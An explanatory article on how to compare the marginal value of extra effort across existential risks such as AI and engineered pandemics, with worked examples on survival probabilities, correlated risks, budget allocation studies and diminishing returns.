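# Where one more unit of effort does most to reduce existential risk

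## What the next unit of effort is and how its value is calculated

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, who surveyed these risks in *The Precipice* (2020), counts three outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes (MichaelA's forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*). Possible causes include advanced AI, engineered pathogens, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids.

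Someone with a year of work or a sum of money to give has to choose among the fields that deal with existential risks. It is more useful to compare what one more unit of effort would achieve in each field, on top of what others already do, than to rank the risks by size. A ranking by size shows how much humanity would gain from removing a whole risk, which no single donor or worker can do. The two rankings can differ, often by a lot.

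### Total, average and marginal value

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours explains the difference with fruit picking in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*. To add illustrative numbers, suppose pickers at a large apple tree gather 60 apples in the first hour, 30 in the second and 10 in the third, because they start with the branches that are easiest to reach. The total value of their work is 100 apples, and the average value is about 33 apples an hour. A fourth hour would yield perhaps 5 apples, which is the marginal value, or the good done by one more unit of effort given the effort already in place. Nobody has picked from a small tree nearby, where the first hour would yield 20 apples. The next hour should therefore go to the small tree, even though the large one holds more fruit and has the better average.

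Childhood vaccination is a real example of this. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Organisations such as Gavi have since taken up most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. A donor who relied on the historical average would expect far too much from the next dollar.

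Counterfactual value, which is easy to confuse with marginal value, is the difference between what happens if an actor acts and what would have happened otherwise. It includes how other people react, whereas marginal value holds their effort fixed. Suppose a picker spends the hour at the small tree, and a neighbour who was about to do the same goes home instead. The hour's marginal value is still 20 apples, but the picker's counterfactual value is zero because the neighbour would have picked the same apples.

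### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Marginal value is hard to estimate in one go, so people who compare causes usually break it into three factors. The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing good that achieve most per unit of resources, calls this the ITN framework. The definitions in the EA Forum's *ITN framework* are ratios:

- importance = good done / % of the problem solved
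- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

When you multiply these together, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose a field spends $10 million a year (the figures here are invented). An extra $1 million is a 10% increase (neglectedness). Each 10% increase solves 1% of the problem (tractability), and each 1% of the problem is worth 500 lives (importance), so the extra million saves 500 lives. If the field already spent $100 million, and the problem were just as large and tractable, the same million would be a 1% increase and would save 50 lives.

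Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave it the quantitative form above, and 80,000 Hours adopted it under the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed a variant that replaces neglectedness with "leverage". Leverage describes how existing work affects the cost-effectiveness of more work, so it also suits problems without diminishing returns.

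The result depends heavily on how the analyst defines the problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* warns that narrow problems tend to outscore broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of it. Importance and neglectedness must also refer to the same problem. Comparing the risk from engineered pandemics alone with all government spending on infectious disease mixes two problems and gives a meaningless answer. When measuring neglectedness, 80,000 Hours counts only effort deliberately directed at the problem. Work that helps by accident is reflected in tractability, because new money achieves less where others have already tried the promising approaches.

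People disagree about how much weight neglectedness deserves. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement prize it with little justification. Even 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good sign only when other people have ignored a problem for bad reasons. Its example of a problem neglected for good reason is ageing research, where few people work on stopping the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it would be very hard.

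### The calculation for existential risk

For existential risks the "good done" is a higher chance that humanity survives with its potential intact. Write S for the overall survival probability, the chance of getting through all the existential risks in a period. Then:

marginal value of work on risk i = (value of survival) × (change in S per change in risk i) × (change in risk i per unit of effort)

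The first factor is the same for every risk, so it can be ignored when choosing which risk to work on. This assumes that all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* gives the usual defence, which is that extinction and permanent collapse may differ somewhat in how bad they are, but the difference is minor compared with the gap between either of them and a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. Risks then differ only in probability. The entry also lists two exceptions. A catastrophe that filled the future with suffering would be much worse than extinction. And some technologies, including AI, create a risk while also bringing humanity closer to its potential, so comparing probabilities alone understates their value.

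The second factor converts a cut in one risk into a gain in overall survival. It depends on the chance of surviving everything else, and while the other risks are modest it stays close to one. (Strictly, S rises as the risk falls and the risk falls as effort rises, so the second and third factors are both negative and their product is positive.)

The third factor, the change in a risk per unit of effort, is the one that people dispute most. It breaks down further:

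change in risk i per unit of effort = (size of risk i) × (tractability) × (neglectedness)

Here tractability is how much a given percentage increase in effort reduces a risk, as a proportion of that risk. A 1% proportional reduction takes a 10% risk to 9.9% and a 3% risk to 2.97%. The size of the risk matters because the same proportional reduction removes more from a larger risk, but the formula also multiplies size by two other numbers.

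80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires a forecast, while the other two describe things that already exist. For existential risk, though, the first factor is partly a forecast too. There may be limits on how much tractability varies. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, a forum essay, argues that anyone who claims a hundredfold difference is implicitly claiming something unusual, such as that one of the problems has no feasible plan of attack. A hundredfold range is still wide enough to overturn most rankings.

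### Published estimates of the risks

There are published estimates for at least the size of each risk. The most comprehensive set is in Ord's book, which he discussed with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He put the chance of one from unaligned AI, roughly meaning AI that pursues goals at odds with humanity's, at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

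A very different set came out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, set the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's numbers:

| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
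|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| All risks | 16.7% | 1% | 9.05% |

The columns measure different things. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000 and catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's estimates cover a broader category than extinction and run to 2120. The pandemic figures come from a separate one-off survey, because the institute's funders worried about spreading dangerous information. Definitions explain only part of the gap, since experts and superforecasters disagreed on the same questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Across all risks, the median expert gave 6% and the median superforecaster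 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

All of these numbers are estimates. For natural risks, we can work from humanity's survival record. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% a century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk must be far below 1% a century. No such record exists for AI or engineered pathogens. Ord reached his 10% for AI by giving a 50% chance that something more intelligent than humanity is created this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if that happens. Both inputs are his own judgement, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that he did not expect readers of the book to feel compelled to accept his numbers.

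The tournament had a different weakness. Its organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the distant questions they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other forecasters would say. The forecasts also closed on 31 October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The low AI figure partly reflects doubt that very capable AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) would arrive by 2070.

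Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low. MichaelA found even this surprisingly confident, and a commenter on the post pointed out that a factor of about 3 is the error from rounding to the nearest power of ten. Errors that large could reverse the order at the top of the table, putting AI at 3.3% and engineered pandemics at 10%. MichaelA also could not tell whether "unaligned AI" included catastrophes in which people deliberately misuse AI that obeys them.

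Ord's figures also don't fit the formula exactly, because his 1 in 6 already allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He would put the total at about 1 in 3 if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks. The marginal value of a unit of effort depends on the risk that remains given the effort in place, and a forecast that includes an unknown amount of future effort is only a proxy for that risk.

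Ord has since revised his views but has not published a new table. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and pandemic and AI risk had changed in many ways with no clear overall direction. On climate, emissions were no longer following the worst pathway, and climate scientists had narrowed their likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. On nuclear war, he cited the invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the US and Russia, and a major funder's withdrawal from the field. The funder's withdrawal raises neglectedness as well as risk. He gave no new numbers because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038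 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems that could take over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. That date bears more on the timing of the AI risk than on its size.

The tournament also offers slight evidence that forecasters distinguish the size of a risk from the value of the next unit of effort. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. Yet when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, AI received the largest share. When the question was how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody had yet spent anything, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin. That is plausible, but the two questions concerned different kinds of risk, which may also explain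 the difference. The $10,000 question was about existential risk, where the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war, while the $50 billion question was about catastrophic risk, where they ranked nuclear war higher.

### A worked example with two risks

Suppose humanity faces only two existential risks over some period, a 10% risk from AI and a 3% risk from engineered pandemics. These are Ord's figures, with the second rounded. A community has 100 units of effort, each a year of skilled work and the money to support it, and it puts 90 into AI risk and 10 into pandemics. The split is invented for the arithmetic. A newcomer arrives with one more unit.

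We assume for now that the two risks are equally tractable, so that a 10% increase in effort reduces either risk by 1% of its current level. We leave out the second factor in the formula, which is close to one for both.

| | AI | Engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 10% | 3% |
| Effort in place | 90 units | 10 units |
| Increase from one more unit | 1.11% | 10% |
| Proportional reduction in the risk | 0.111% | 1% |
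| Reduction in percentage points | 0.011 | 0.030 |

The newcomer does 2.7 times as much good in pandemics, although the risk from AI is more than three times as large. AI work would have to be 2.7 times as tractable to do as much good. That is a small difference by the field's standards. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, so a factor of 2.7 is less than one point. It treats a gap of three points or fewer as a close call.

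The result also depends on whose forecasts are used. With the superforecasters' extinction figures, AI is 38 times as large a risk as pandemics. That outweighs the ninefold difference in neglectedness, so the newcomer does about 4 times as much good in AI. With their catastrophe figures, the advantage returns to pandemics, where the newcomer does about 3.4 times as much good. Only the ratio between the two risks affects the choice, so forecasters who give extinction from AI a much lower probability than Ord gives existential catastrophe from AI can still have a stronger case than he does for putting the next unit there.

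## How separate risks combine into one chance of survival

The worked example treated cutting AI risk by a percentage point as worth the same as cutting pandemic risk by a percentage point. That is nearly right when the risks are 10% and 3%, but it would be badly wrong if AI risk were 90%. Humanity has to survive every risk, so cutting one only helps in futures where no other catastrophe would have happened.

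### The survival product

Suppose the risks are independent, meaning that whether one catastrophe happens has no bearing on whether another does. If p₁ is the probability of the first catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − p₁. The chance of avoiding all of them is the product:

S = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With an AI risk of 10% and a pandemic risk of 3%, the chance of survival, S, is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3%, so the total risk is 12.7%. Adding the two risks gives 13%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the 0.3% of cases where both catastrophes would have happened.

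If we reduce risk i slightly and leave the others unchanged, each percentage point removed adds S/(1 − pᵢ) percentage points to S, because that is the product of the other factors. (In calculus, the derivative of S with respect to pᵢ is −S/(1 − pᵢ).) A point off AI risk adds 0.97 points of survival, because humanity has a 97% chance of avoiding the pandemic. A point off pandemic risk adds only 0.90, so a point off AI risk is worth about 1.08 times as much.

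Tractability concerns proportional reductions, for which the ratio is much larger. Reducing a risk by 1% of its size lowers it by 0.01 × pᵢ and so adds 0.01 × S × pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) to the chance of survival. This adds 0.097 percentage points for AI and 0.027 for pandemics, a ratio of about 3.6. Nearly all of this ratio comes from AI being 3.3 times as large a risk, and the remaining factor of 1.08 comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each risk.

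The product matters more as the larger risk grows. The table keeps pandemic risk at 3% and raises AI risk:

| | AI risk 10% | AI risk 50% | AI risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall survival probability | 87.3% | 48.5% | 9.7% |
| Gain from one point off AI risk | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Gain from one point off pandemic risk | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Ratio for one percentage point | 1.08 | 1.9 | 9.7 |
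| Ratio for a 1% proportional reduction | 3.6 | 32 | 291 |

If pandemic risk stays fixed, cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by the same amount whether AI risk is high or low. Cutting pandemic risk by one point helps less as AI risk rises, because it more often prevents a pandemic in a future where AI would have ended people's prospects anyway.

In the worked example, the newcomer found that one more unit of effort did 2.7 times as much good in pandemics as in AI. Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk lowers that figure to 2.5. If AI risk were 50%, the same unit would do about 3.6 times as much good in AI as in pandemics. AI becomes the better choice when its risk is above about 22%, compared with 27% without the multiplication, so multiplying changes the newcomer's decision only if they put AI risk between those two figures.

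### Dividing a budget among large risks

When several risks are large, the best project may not be the one that adds the most percentage points to a survival chance. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) gives the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. One project would raise the 4% to 9%, and another would raise the 40% to 80%. The first project is better, even though it adds only 5 percentage points and the second adds 40. It leaves humanity with a 9% × 40% = 3.6% chance of surviving both catastrophes, compared with 4% × 80% = 3.2% for the second. Because the separate chances are multiplied together, the better project is the one that raises a chance by the larger factor, which is 2.25 for the first project and 2 for the second.

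In the same paper, Elga and colleagues derive the best way to divide a whole budget. Let sᵢ be the current chance of surviving risk i, and let aᵢ, its "addressability", be the amount by which each dollar raises that chance. A dollar spent on risk i multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 + aᵢ/sᵢ. The next dollar should therefore go to the risk with the lowest sᵢ/aᵢ, a ratio they call the risk's complacency. A low ratio means the risk is hard to survive, cheap to reduce, or both.

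Spending on a risk improves the chance of surviving it, so its complacency rises, by exactly one for each dollar. Once it reaches the level of the next-lowest risk, the two should share further money equally, until they reach a third, and so on. If k risks end up with funding out of a total budget T, each of them gets:

spending on risk i = T/k + (average complacency of the k risks − complacency of risk i)

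Suppose that each project in the example would use the whole budget, and that improvement is proportional to spending. A risk's complacency is then its survival chance divided by the improvement the whole budget would buy. This is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 for the risk with a 4% survival chance and 0.40/0.40 = 1.0 for the risk with a 40% survival chance. The first fifth of the money goes to the first risk, which raises its complacency to 1.0, and the rest is divided equally. The first risk ends up with 60% of the budget and the second with 40%. Their survival chances become 7% and 56%, and overall survival is 3.92%, which is higher than either project alone would achieve. An even split would give 3.90%, so in this example a planner can be some way off the best allocation and lose very little.

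### Whether people allocate this way

To find out how people handle such problems, Elga and colleagues asked participants to act as the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divide a hypothetical $100 million among three independent risks. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how far the full budget would reduce it. The researchers built 120 tasks and gave each participant six. They recruited 1,199 people in the United States in November 2023 and analysed responses from the 783 who finished and passed an attention check.

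Participants spread their money too evenly. Elga and colleagues measured the spread by entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when each of the three gets a third. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the optimal allocations averaged 0.83. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that savers divide their pension contributions naively among the funds on offer.

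Participants also gave too little weight to how likely humanity was to survive each risk. When the researchers sorted the risks into six bands by chance of survival, participants gave too little to the lowest band, by 0.45 standard deviations, and too much to the third and fourth, by 0.50 and 0.60. They did much better with addressability, where no band was off by more than 0.13 standard deviations.

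The same contrast appears in a simple model in which people weigh survival chances and addressability separately. Imitating the optimal allocations requires a weight of 3.63 on survival chances and 2.98 on addressability, whereas the weights that best fitted the participants were 0.97 and 2.39. The researchers also checked whether people had misunderstood the task and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances. That would mean putting everything into the most addressable risk, and the participants' choices did not fit that pattern.

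In January 2024 the researchers tried two new wordings on new participants, bringing the total analysed to 2,072. One group of 797 read the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw how much the full budget would multiply each survival chance, which is almost the answer to the problem. Neither wording helped. The two groups' average allocations correlated at 0.83 and 0.90 with those from the first experiment. If anything, they were further from the optimum, correlating with the optimal allocations at 0.52 in both groups, compared with 0.74 in the first experiment.

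The three shares in every task add up to 100%, so the mean allocations had to be equal across the wordings whatever people did. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the paper's finding that the means didn't differ. The multiplying factors also confused people, and 59% of those who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions. The 492 who remained were therefore a more select group, but they still did no better.

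Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with how much it would reduce the total risk, instead of asking them to compare individual projects. That seems sensible, because decision-makers would not have to do the multiplication themselves, but neither experiment tested it. The participants were laypeople working with abstract disasters, and the researchers say they would want to repeat the study with policymakers before making stronger recommendations.

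### How much the product matters when risks are small

Vasco Grilo objected in a comment on a forum post in which Elga presented the paper. In the post's example task, the three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so humanity began with a 0.08% chance of surviving. Grilo thinks the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100%. If so, the chance of survival rises by almost exactly the sum of the cuts in the separate risks, and one can compare projects by how many percentage points of risk they remove per dollar.

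His argument follows from expanding the product. If two risks r₁ and r₂ fall by small amounts d₁ and d₂, then:

gain in S = (1 − r₂) × d₁ + (1 − r₁) × d₂ + d₁ × d₂

The last term is tiny when both cuts are small. If neither risk is above 10%, both brackets lie between 0.9 and 1, and the gain is roughly d₁ + d₂.

Elga largely agreed. He calculated that when survival chances are 90% and 99%, raising the 90% chance slightly is worth 10% more than raising the 99% chance by the same amount. If the lower chance were 80%, the advantage would be about 24%. He called the difference modest for survival chances above 90%, and noted that Ord makes the same point about very small risks in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. *A critique of The Precipice* finds fault with much of the book's sixth chapter but praises Ord's account of how risks combine as very solid. Four people wrote the critique for Training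 for Good's Red Team Challenge.

Grilo's objection holds for anyone with views like Ord's. With AI risk at 10%, multiplying the survival chances can raise the value of work on AI relative to work on any smaller risk by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. Ord and the superforecasters differ by far more than that on the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk. The objection is weaker for people who think an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, because the limit rises with AI risk and reaches a factor of ten at 90%.

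The budget rule also has a weakness when survival chances are high. In the worked example, one unit of pandemic work adds 0.0003 to a survival chance of 0.97, which gives a complacency of about 3,200 units, compared with 8,100 for AI. Under the rule, pandemics would receive the next 4,900 units before AI received any, even though 100 units would eliminate pandemic risk at the assumed rate. This happens because the rule assumes that every dollar buys the same improvement, which Elga and colleagues admit is unrealistic in most situations. Grilo reached a similar all-or-nothing conclusion and also said he was ignoring diminishing returns.

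People also misjudge risks that are small enough for the product to make little difference. In an experiment described in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants earned money over 100 rounds, each with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction". Anyone who drew extinction lost their whole bonus and could earn nothing more. Before each draw, participants could pay to reduce the risk, and every £0.02 halved it. A person who faced a 2.5% risk in every round and never paid would have about an 8% chance of reaching the end. Paying £0.02 in every round would raise that to 28%.

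Each 2p halves a risk, so the first 2p removes 5 percentage points from a 10% risk but only 1.25 points from a 2.5% risk. At any point in the game, a player has the same amount to lose whichever risk comes up, so the best strategy is to keep halving each risk until it falls to roughly the same low level. That takes two more halvings, or 4p more, for a 10% risk than for a 2.5% risk. Participants spent too much on the small risks and too little on the larger ones. They also failed to adjust properly as the game went on, and they went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy, which the researchers calculated for each choice. Spending too much on small risks would also be a mistake in Grilo's world, because a proportional cut removes more from a large risk than from a small one.

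### What correlation does

Multiplying the chances of surviving each risk assumes that the risks are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the habit of treating existential risks as nearly independent and dividing them into separate cause areas such as AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Reckless governments, for example, might be worse at handling both AI and pathogens, which would make the two risks positively correlated. They would be negatively correlated if governments that concentrated on one danger tended to neglect the other.

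For two risks of any kind, the chance of survival is:

S = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + (chance that both catastrophes would happen)

Humanity can only go extinct once, so "both" here means that each catastrophe would have happened if the other had not. If a cut in a risk falls evenly across all the futures where that catastrophe would happen, then each percentage point is worth one minus the chance that the other catastrophe would have happened in those futures too. For an AI risk of 10% and a pandemic risk of 3%:

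| Chance that both would happen | Overall survival probability | Gain from one point off AI risk | Gain from one point off pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (never together) | 87.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3% (independent) | 87.3% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 1.5% (half of pandemics) | 88.5% | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 3% (all pandemics) | 90.0% | 0.70 | 0.00 |

If the size of each risk stays fixed, positive correlation raises the overall chance of survival, because the two catastrophes fall in the same futures more often and leave more futures free of both. It also lowers the value of working on either risk, especially the smaller one. In the bottom row, preventing a pandemic achieves nothing because AI would have been fatal anyway in every future with a pandemic.

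The newcomer should still choose pandemics unless the two risks are so strongly correlated that more than about 70% of the futures with a catastrophic pandemic would also have had an AI catastrophe. That threshold is extreme. For example, the world might be equally likely to be careless, with an AI risk of 18% and a pandemic risk of 5.4%, or careful, with risks of 2% and 0.6%, which keeps the averages at 10% and 3%. Both risks are nine times as high in the careless world, but both catastrophes would happen in only 0.49% of futures, and the newcomer would still do 2.4 times as much good by working on pandemics.

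The correlation is more useful in practice as a sign that the two risks may share a cause. If carelessness makes both worse, work that makes the world less careless would reduce both.

### Work that changes several risks

Some work has no single risk to its name. Its value is the sum of its effects on each risk, with each effect converted into survival:

gain in S ≈ sum over all risks of [S/(1 − pᵢ)] × (reduction in pᵢ)

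An existential risk factor is a condition that makes existential catastrophes more likely, without necessarily being one itself. The usual example is war between great powers. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* argues that tension between these powers is dangerous even if they never fight. During the Cold War, the number of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, and the Soviet Union kept developing bioweapons for decades after signing the treaty that banned them. Rivalry over AI could similarly lead countries to neglect safety to move faster. Ord has guessed that as much as a tenth of this century's existential risk would disappear if great-power war were no longer possible.

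80,000 Hours puts the chance of such a war before 2050 at about one in three. Suppose that this is also the chance of war in the worked example, and that war raises AI risk from 9% to 12% and pandemic risk from 2.5% to 4%. (These effects are invented, but they keep the average risks at 10% and 3%, and they make war responsible for about a tenth of the total, as in Ord's guess.) Each percentage point off the chance of war then has these effects:

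- AI risk falls by 0.03 points, which adds 0.029 points of survival.
- Pandemic risk falls by 0.015 points, which adds about 0.014 points of survival.

The total is about 0.043 points. The exact figure is 0.042, because a shared cause makes the two risks slightly correlated. Counting only the effect of peace work on AI risk would miss a third of its value, and counting only its effect on pandemic risk would miss two-thirds.

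A risk factor such as war can account for a large share of the danger and still be a poor place for the next unit of work. One unit of pandemic work adds 0.027 percentage points to the chance of survival, and one unit of AI work adds 0.011. A unit of peace work would have to lower the chance of war by about 0.64 percentage points, say from 33.3% to 32.7%, to match the pandemic work, and by about 0.25 points to match the AI work. Either reduction is a lot to expect from one person in a year. 80,000 Hours says that thousands of people already work on preventing war and that reducing the risk seems very difficult, though it thinks some approaches remain neglected, such as expertise in both geopolitics and AI.

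The sum can also settle some arguments that seem to involve different standards. *A critique of The Precipice* gives the example of one person who favours work on AI because it is the most probable risk, and another who favours work on nuclear war partly because it is a risk factor. The critique says that Ord's book offers no clear way to combine such considerations. In principle, these two can be combined by adding the extra risk that a nuclear war would create elsewhere to its direct risk. However, that extra risk is hard to estimate and more uncertain than most of the direct risks.

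A project can also lower one risk while raising another. Suppose a project to develop powerful AI tools for designing vaccines cuts pandemic risk by 0.03 points but raises AI risk by 0.02. The cut in pandemic risk alone would raise the chance of survival by 0.027 points, but the added AI risk reduces the gain to about 0.008. That is less than the newcomer would achieve with a unit of ordinary AI safety work.

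It is easy to count the same danger twice when adding up effects like these. For example, the 80,000 Hours profile puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century between 0.05% and 2%, but a war fought with nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens could also appear in the estimates for those dangers. Under the forum post *How bad could a war get*, one commenter suggested that a figure for war should cover only the risk beyond that from AI, biological and nuclear threats. The reply was that conventional war is hard to separate from war with weapons of mass destruction, because better relations between the US and China would reduce both.

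Engineered pandemics and AI overlap in the same way. If someone uses an AI system to design a pathogen that causes a catastrophe, it could be counted under either heading. Suppose the worked example has a 9% risk from AI alone, a 2% risk from pandemics without AI, and a 1% risk from AI-assisted pandemics. Counting the shared 1% under both headings gives the same 10% and 3% as before, but the total risk is 11.7%, not the 12.7% that results from treating the two headings as independent.

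The label also affects where the newcomer should go. If only the AI heading includes AI-assisted pandemics, a unit of pandemic work does about 1.7 times as much good as a unit of AI work. If only the pandemic heading includes them, it does 2.8 times as much. It is better to list AI-assisted pandemics as a third risk, so that the result doesn't depend on the label, and estimate how much each kind of work reduces it. Pandemic workers might reduce it by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and AI workers by making models refuse to help with dangerous biology. If each kind of work cuts the shared risk by the same proportion as it cuts its own, a unit of pandemic work does 2.5 times as much good as a unit of AI work.

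## How the benefit changes as effort accumulates

In the worked example, the newcomer's one unit of effort does about 2.5 times as much good in pandemics as in AI. If fifty more people made the same calculation and acted on it, the last of them would join a pandemic field of 60 units instead of 10, so their unit would be a much smaller percentage increase. How quickly the value of a unit falls depends on the curve that relates total benefit to total effort.

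People who compare causes usually assume logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Going from 10 units to 20 then helps as much as going from 20 to 40, and the next unit is worth half as much at 20 units as at 10. If z is the effort in place, b is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm:

total benefit = b × ln(z) + a constant

marginal value = b/z

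### Why returns might be logarithmic

The standard argument for this curve comes from Cotton-Barratt, who considered a field, such as a branch of research or a set of laws people lobby for, made up of many problems. Each problem has a difficulty, which is the work it takes to solve, and a benefit. He assumes that difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, so that some problems take a hundred or a thousand times as much work as others. He also assumes that hard problems are as beneficial to solve as easy ones on average, and that no single problem matters far more than the next most important.

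Suppose people know how difficult each problem is but not how much good solving it would do, so they start with the easiest. For example, a field might have ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. The three groups would then take about 10, 100 and 1,000 units respectively. Each group brings roughly the same benefit, so each equal gain takes ten times as much effort as the one before, and total benefit grows logarithmically with effort.

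If people knew everything about the problems, they would start with those that offer the most benefit per unit of work, and Cotton-Barratt argues that the curve would look similar. If difficulties vary much more than benefits, the ratio of benefit to difficulty also spans several orders of magnitude, and the same reasoning applies to batches of problems with similar ratios. People who knew nothing would divide their effort equally among all the problems at once. People in real fields have partial knowledge, so he expects the returns in those fields to lie between these two cases.

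The rule is least accurate for people who know nothing. Cotton-Barratt gives an example with 100 problems of equal benefit, where the easiest has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort, the field has solved 58 problems and is still working on 42. Each of those 42 needs about 0.8 more units before the next one is solved, which comes to about 34 units. After 2,000 units, the field has solved 81 problems, and each of the remaining 19 needs about 2.5 more units, or 47 in total. The marginal value has fallen by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns predict a factor of 2. (If people solved the same problems one at a time from the easiest, the factor would be almost exactly 2.)

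With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor rises to 1.9 because the field is further from running out of problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the discrepancy matters much in practice. It arises because people in the model concentrate on fewer and fewer problems, while in most real fields the number of open questions seems to grow as people work on them.

### Evidence for the curve and its limits

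In a companion post, Cotton-Barratt compared the rule with historical data. If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, the field should progress at a steady rate. Nicholas Rescher reported in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrived steadily while the resources for science grew exponentially. The number of drugs approved in the United States each year also stayed roughly level while research spending rose.

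Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The figure has since risen slightly, although each new drug has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. The decline fits a logarithmic curve, but anything that made each approval more expensive would produce the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the loss of easy discoveries may not explain all of the decline.

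None of this evidence comes from work on existential risk, where nobody can count the catastrophes that a field has prevented. The rule is also weakest at the beginning of a field, when Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic, and towards the end, when he expects them to be lower. He cites a paper by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic curve in mature fields and a square-root curve in new ones. On a square-root curve, doubling the effort cuts marginal value by a factor of only 1.4. Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors as a share of all contributors, which may be a poor measure of progress, but the finding matters here because AI safety and the prevention of engineered pandemics are young fields.

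A logarithmic curve can't hold at the start, because it would make the first bit of effort infinitely valuable. It also implies slow progress later on. In the worked example, a 10% increase in effort cuts AI risk by about 1% of its size, which on a logarithmic curve means that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. Bringing AI risk down from 10% to 5% would then take about 148 times the present effort. Someone who thinks that a field ten times as large could halve the risk must believe either that AI work is about twice as tractable as the example assumes or that the curve isn't logarithmic.

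### Power-law returns

Another way to derive a curve is to start from the opportunities open to a funder. Suppose the funder ranks every way of spending money by its cost-effectiveness, q, which is the good done per dollar. Suppose also that the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, a pattern with a few excellent options and a great many poor ones. The amount of money that the funder could spend at a cost-effectiveness of q or better is then proportional to q^(−α), where a higher α means that money runs out faster at the top of the range. A funder who starts with the best option and works downwards will find, after spending z, that:

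marginal value is proportional to z^(−η), where η = 1/α

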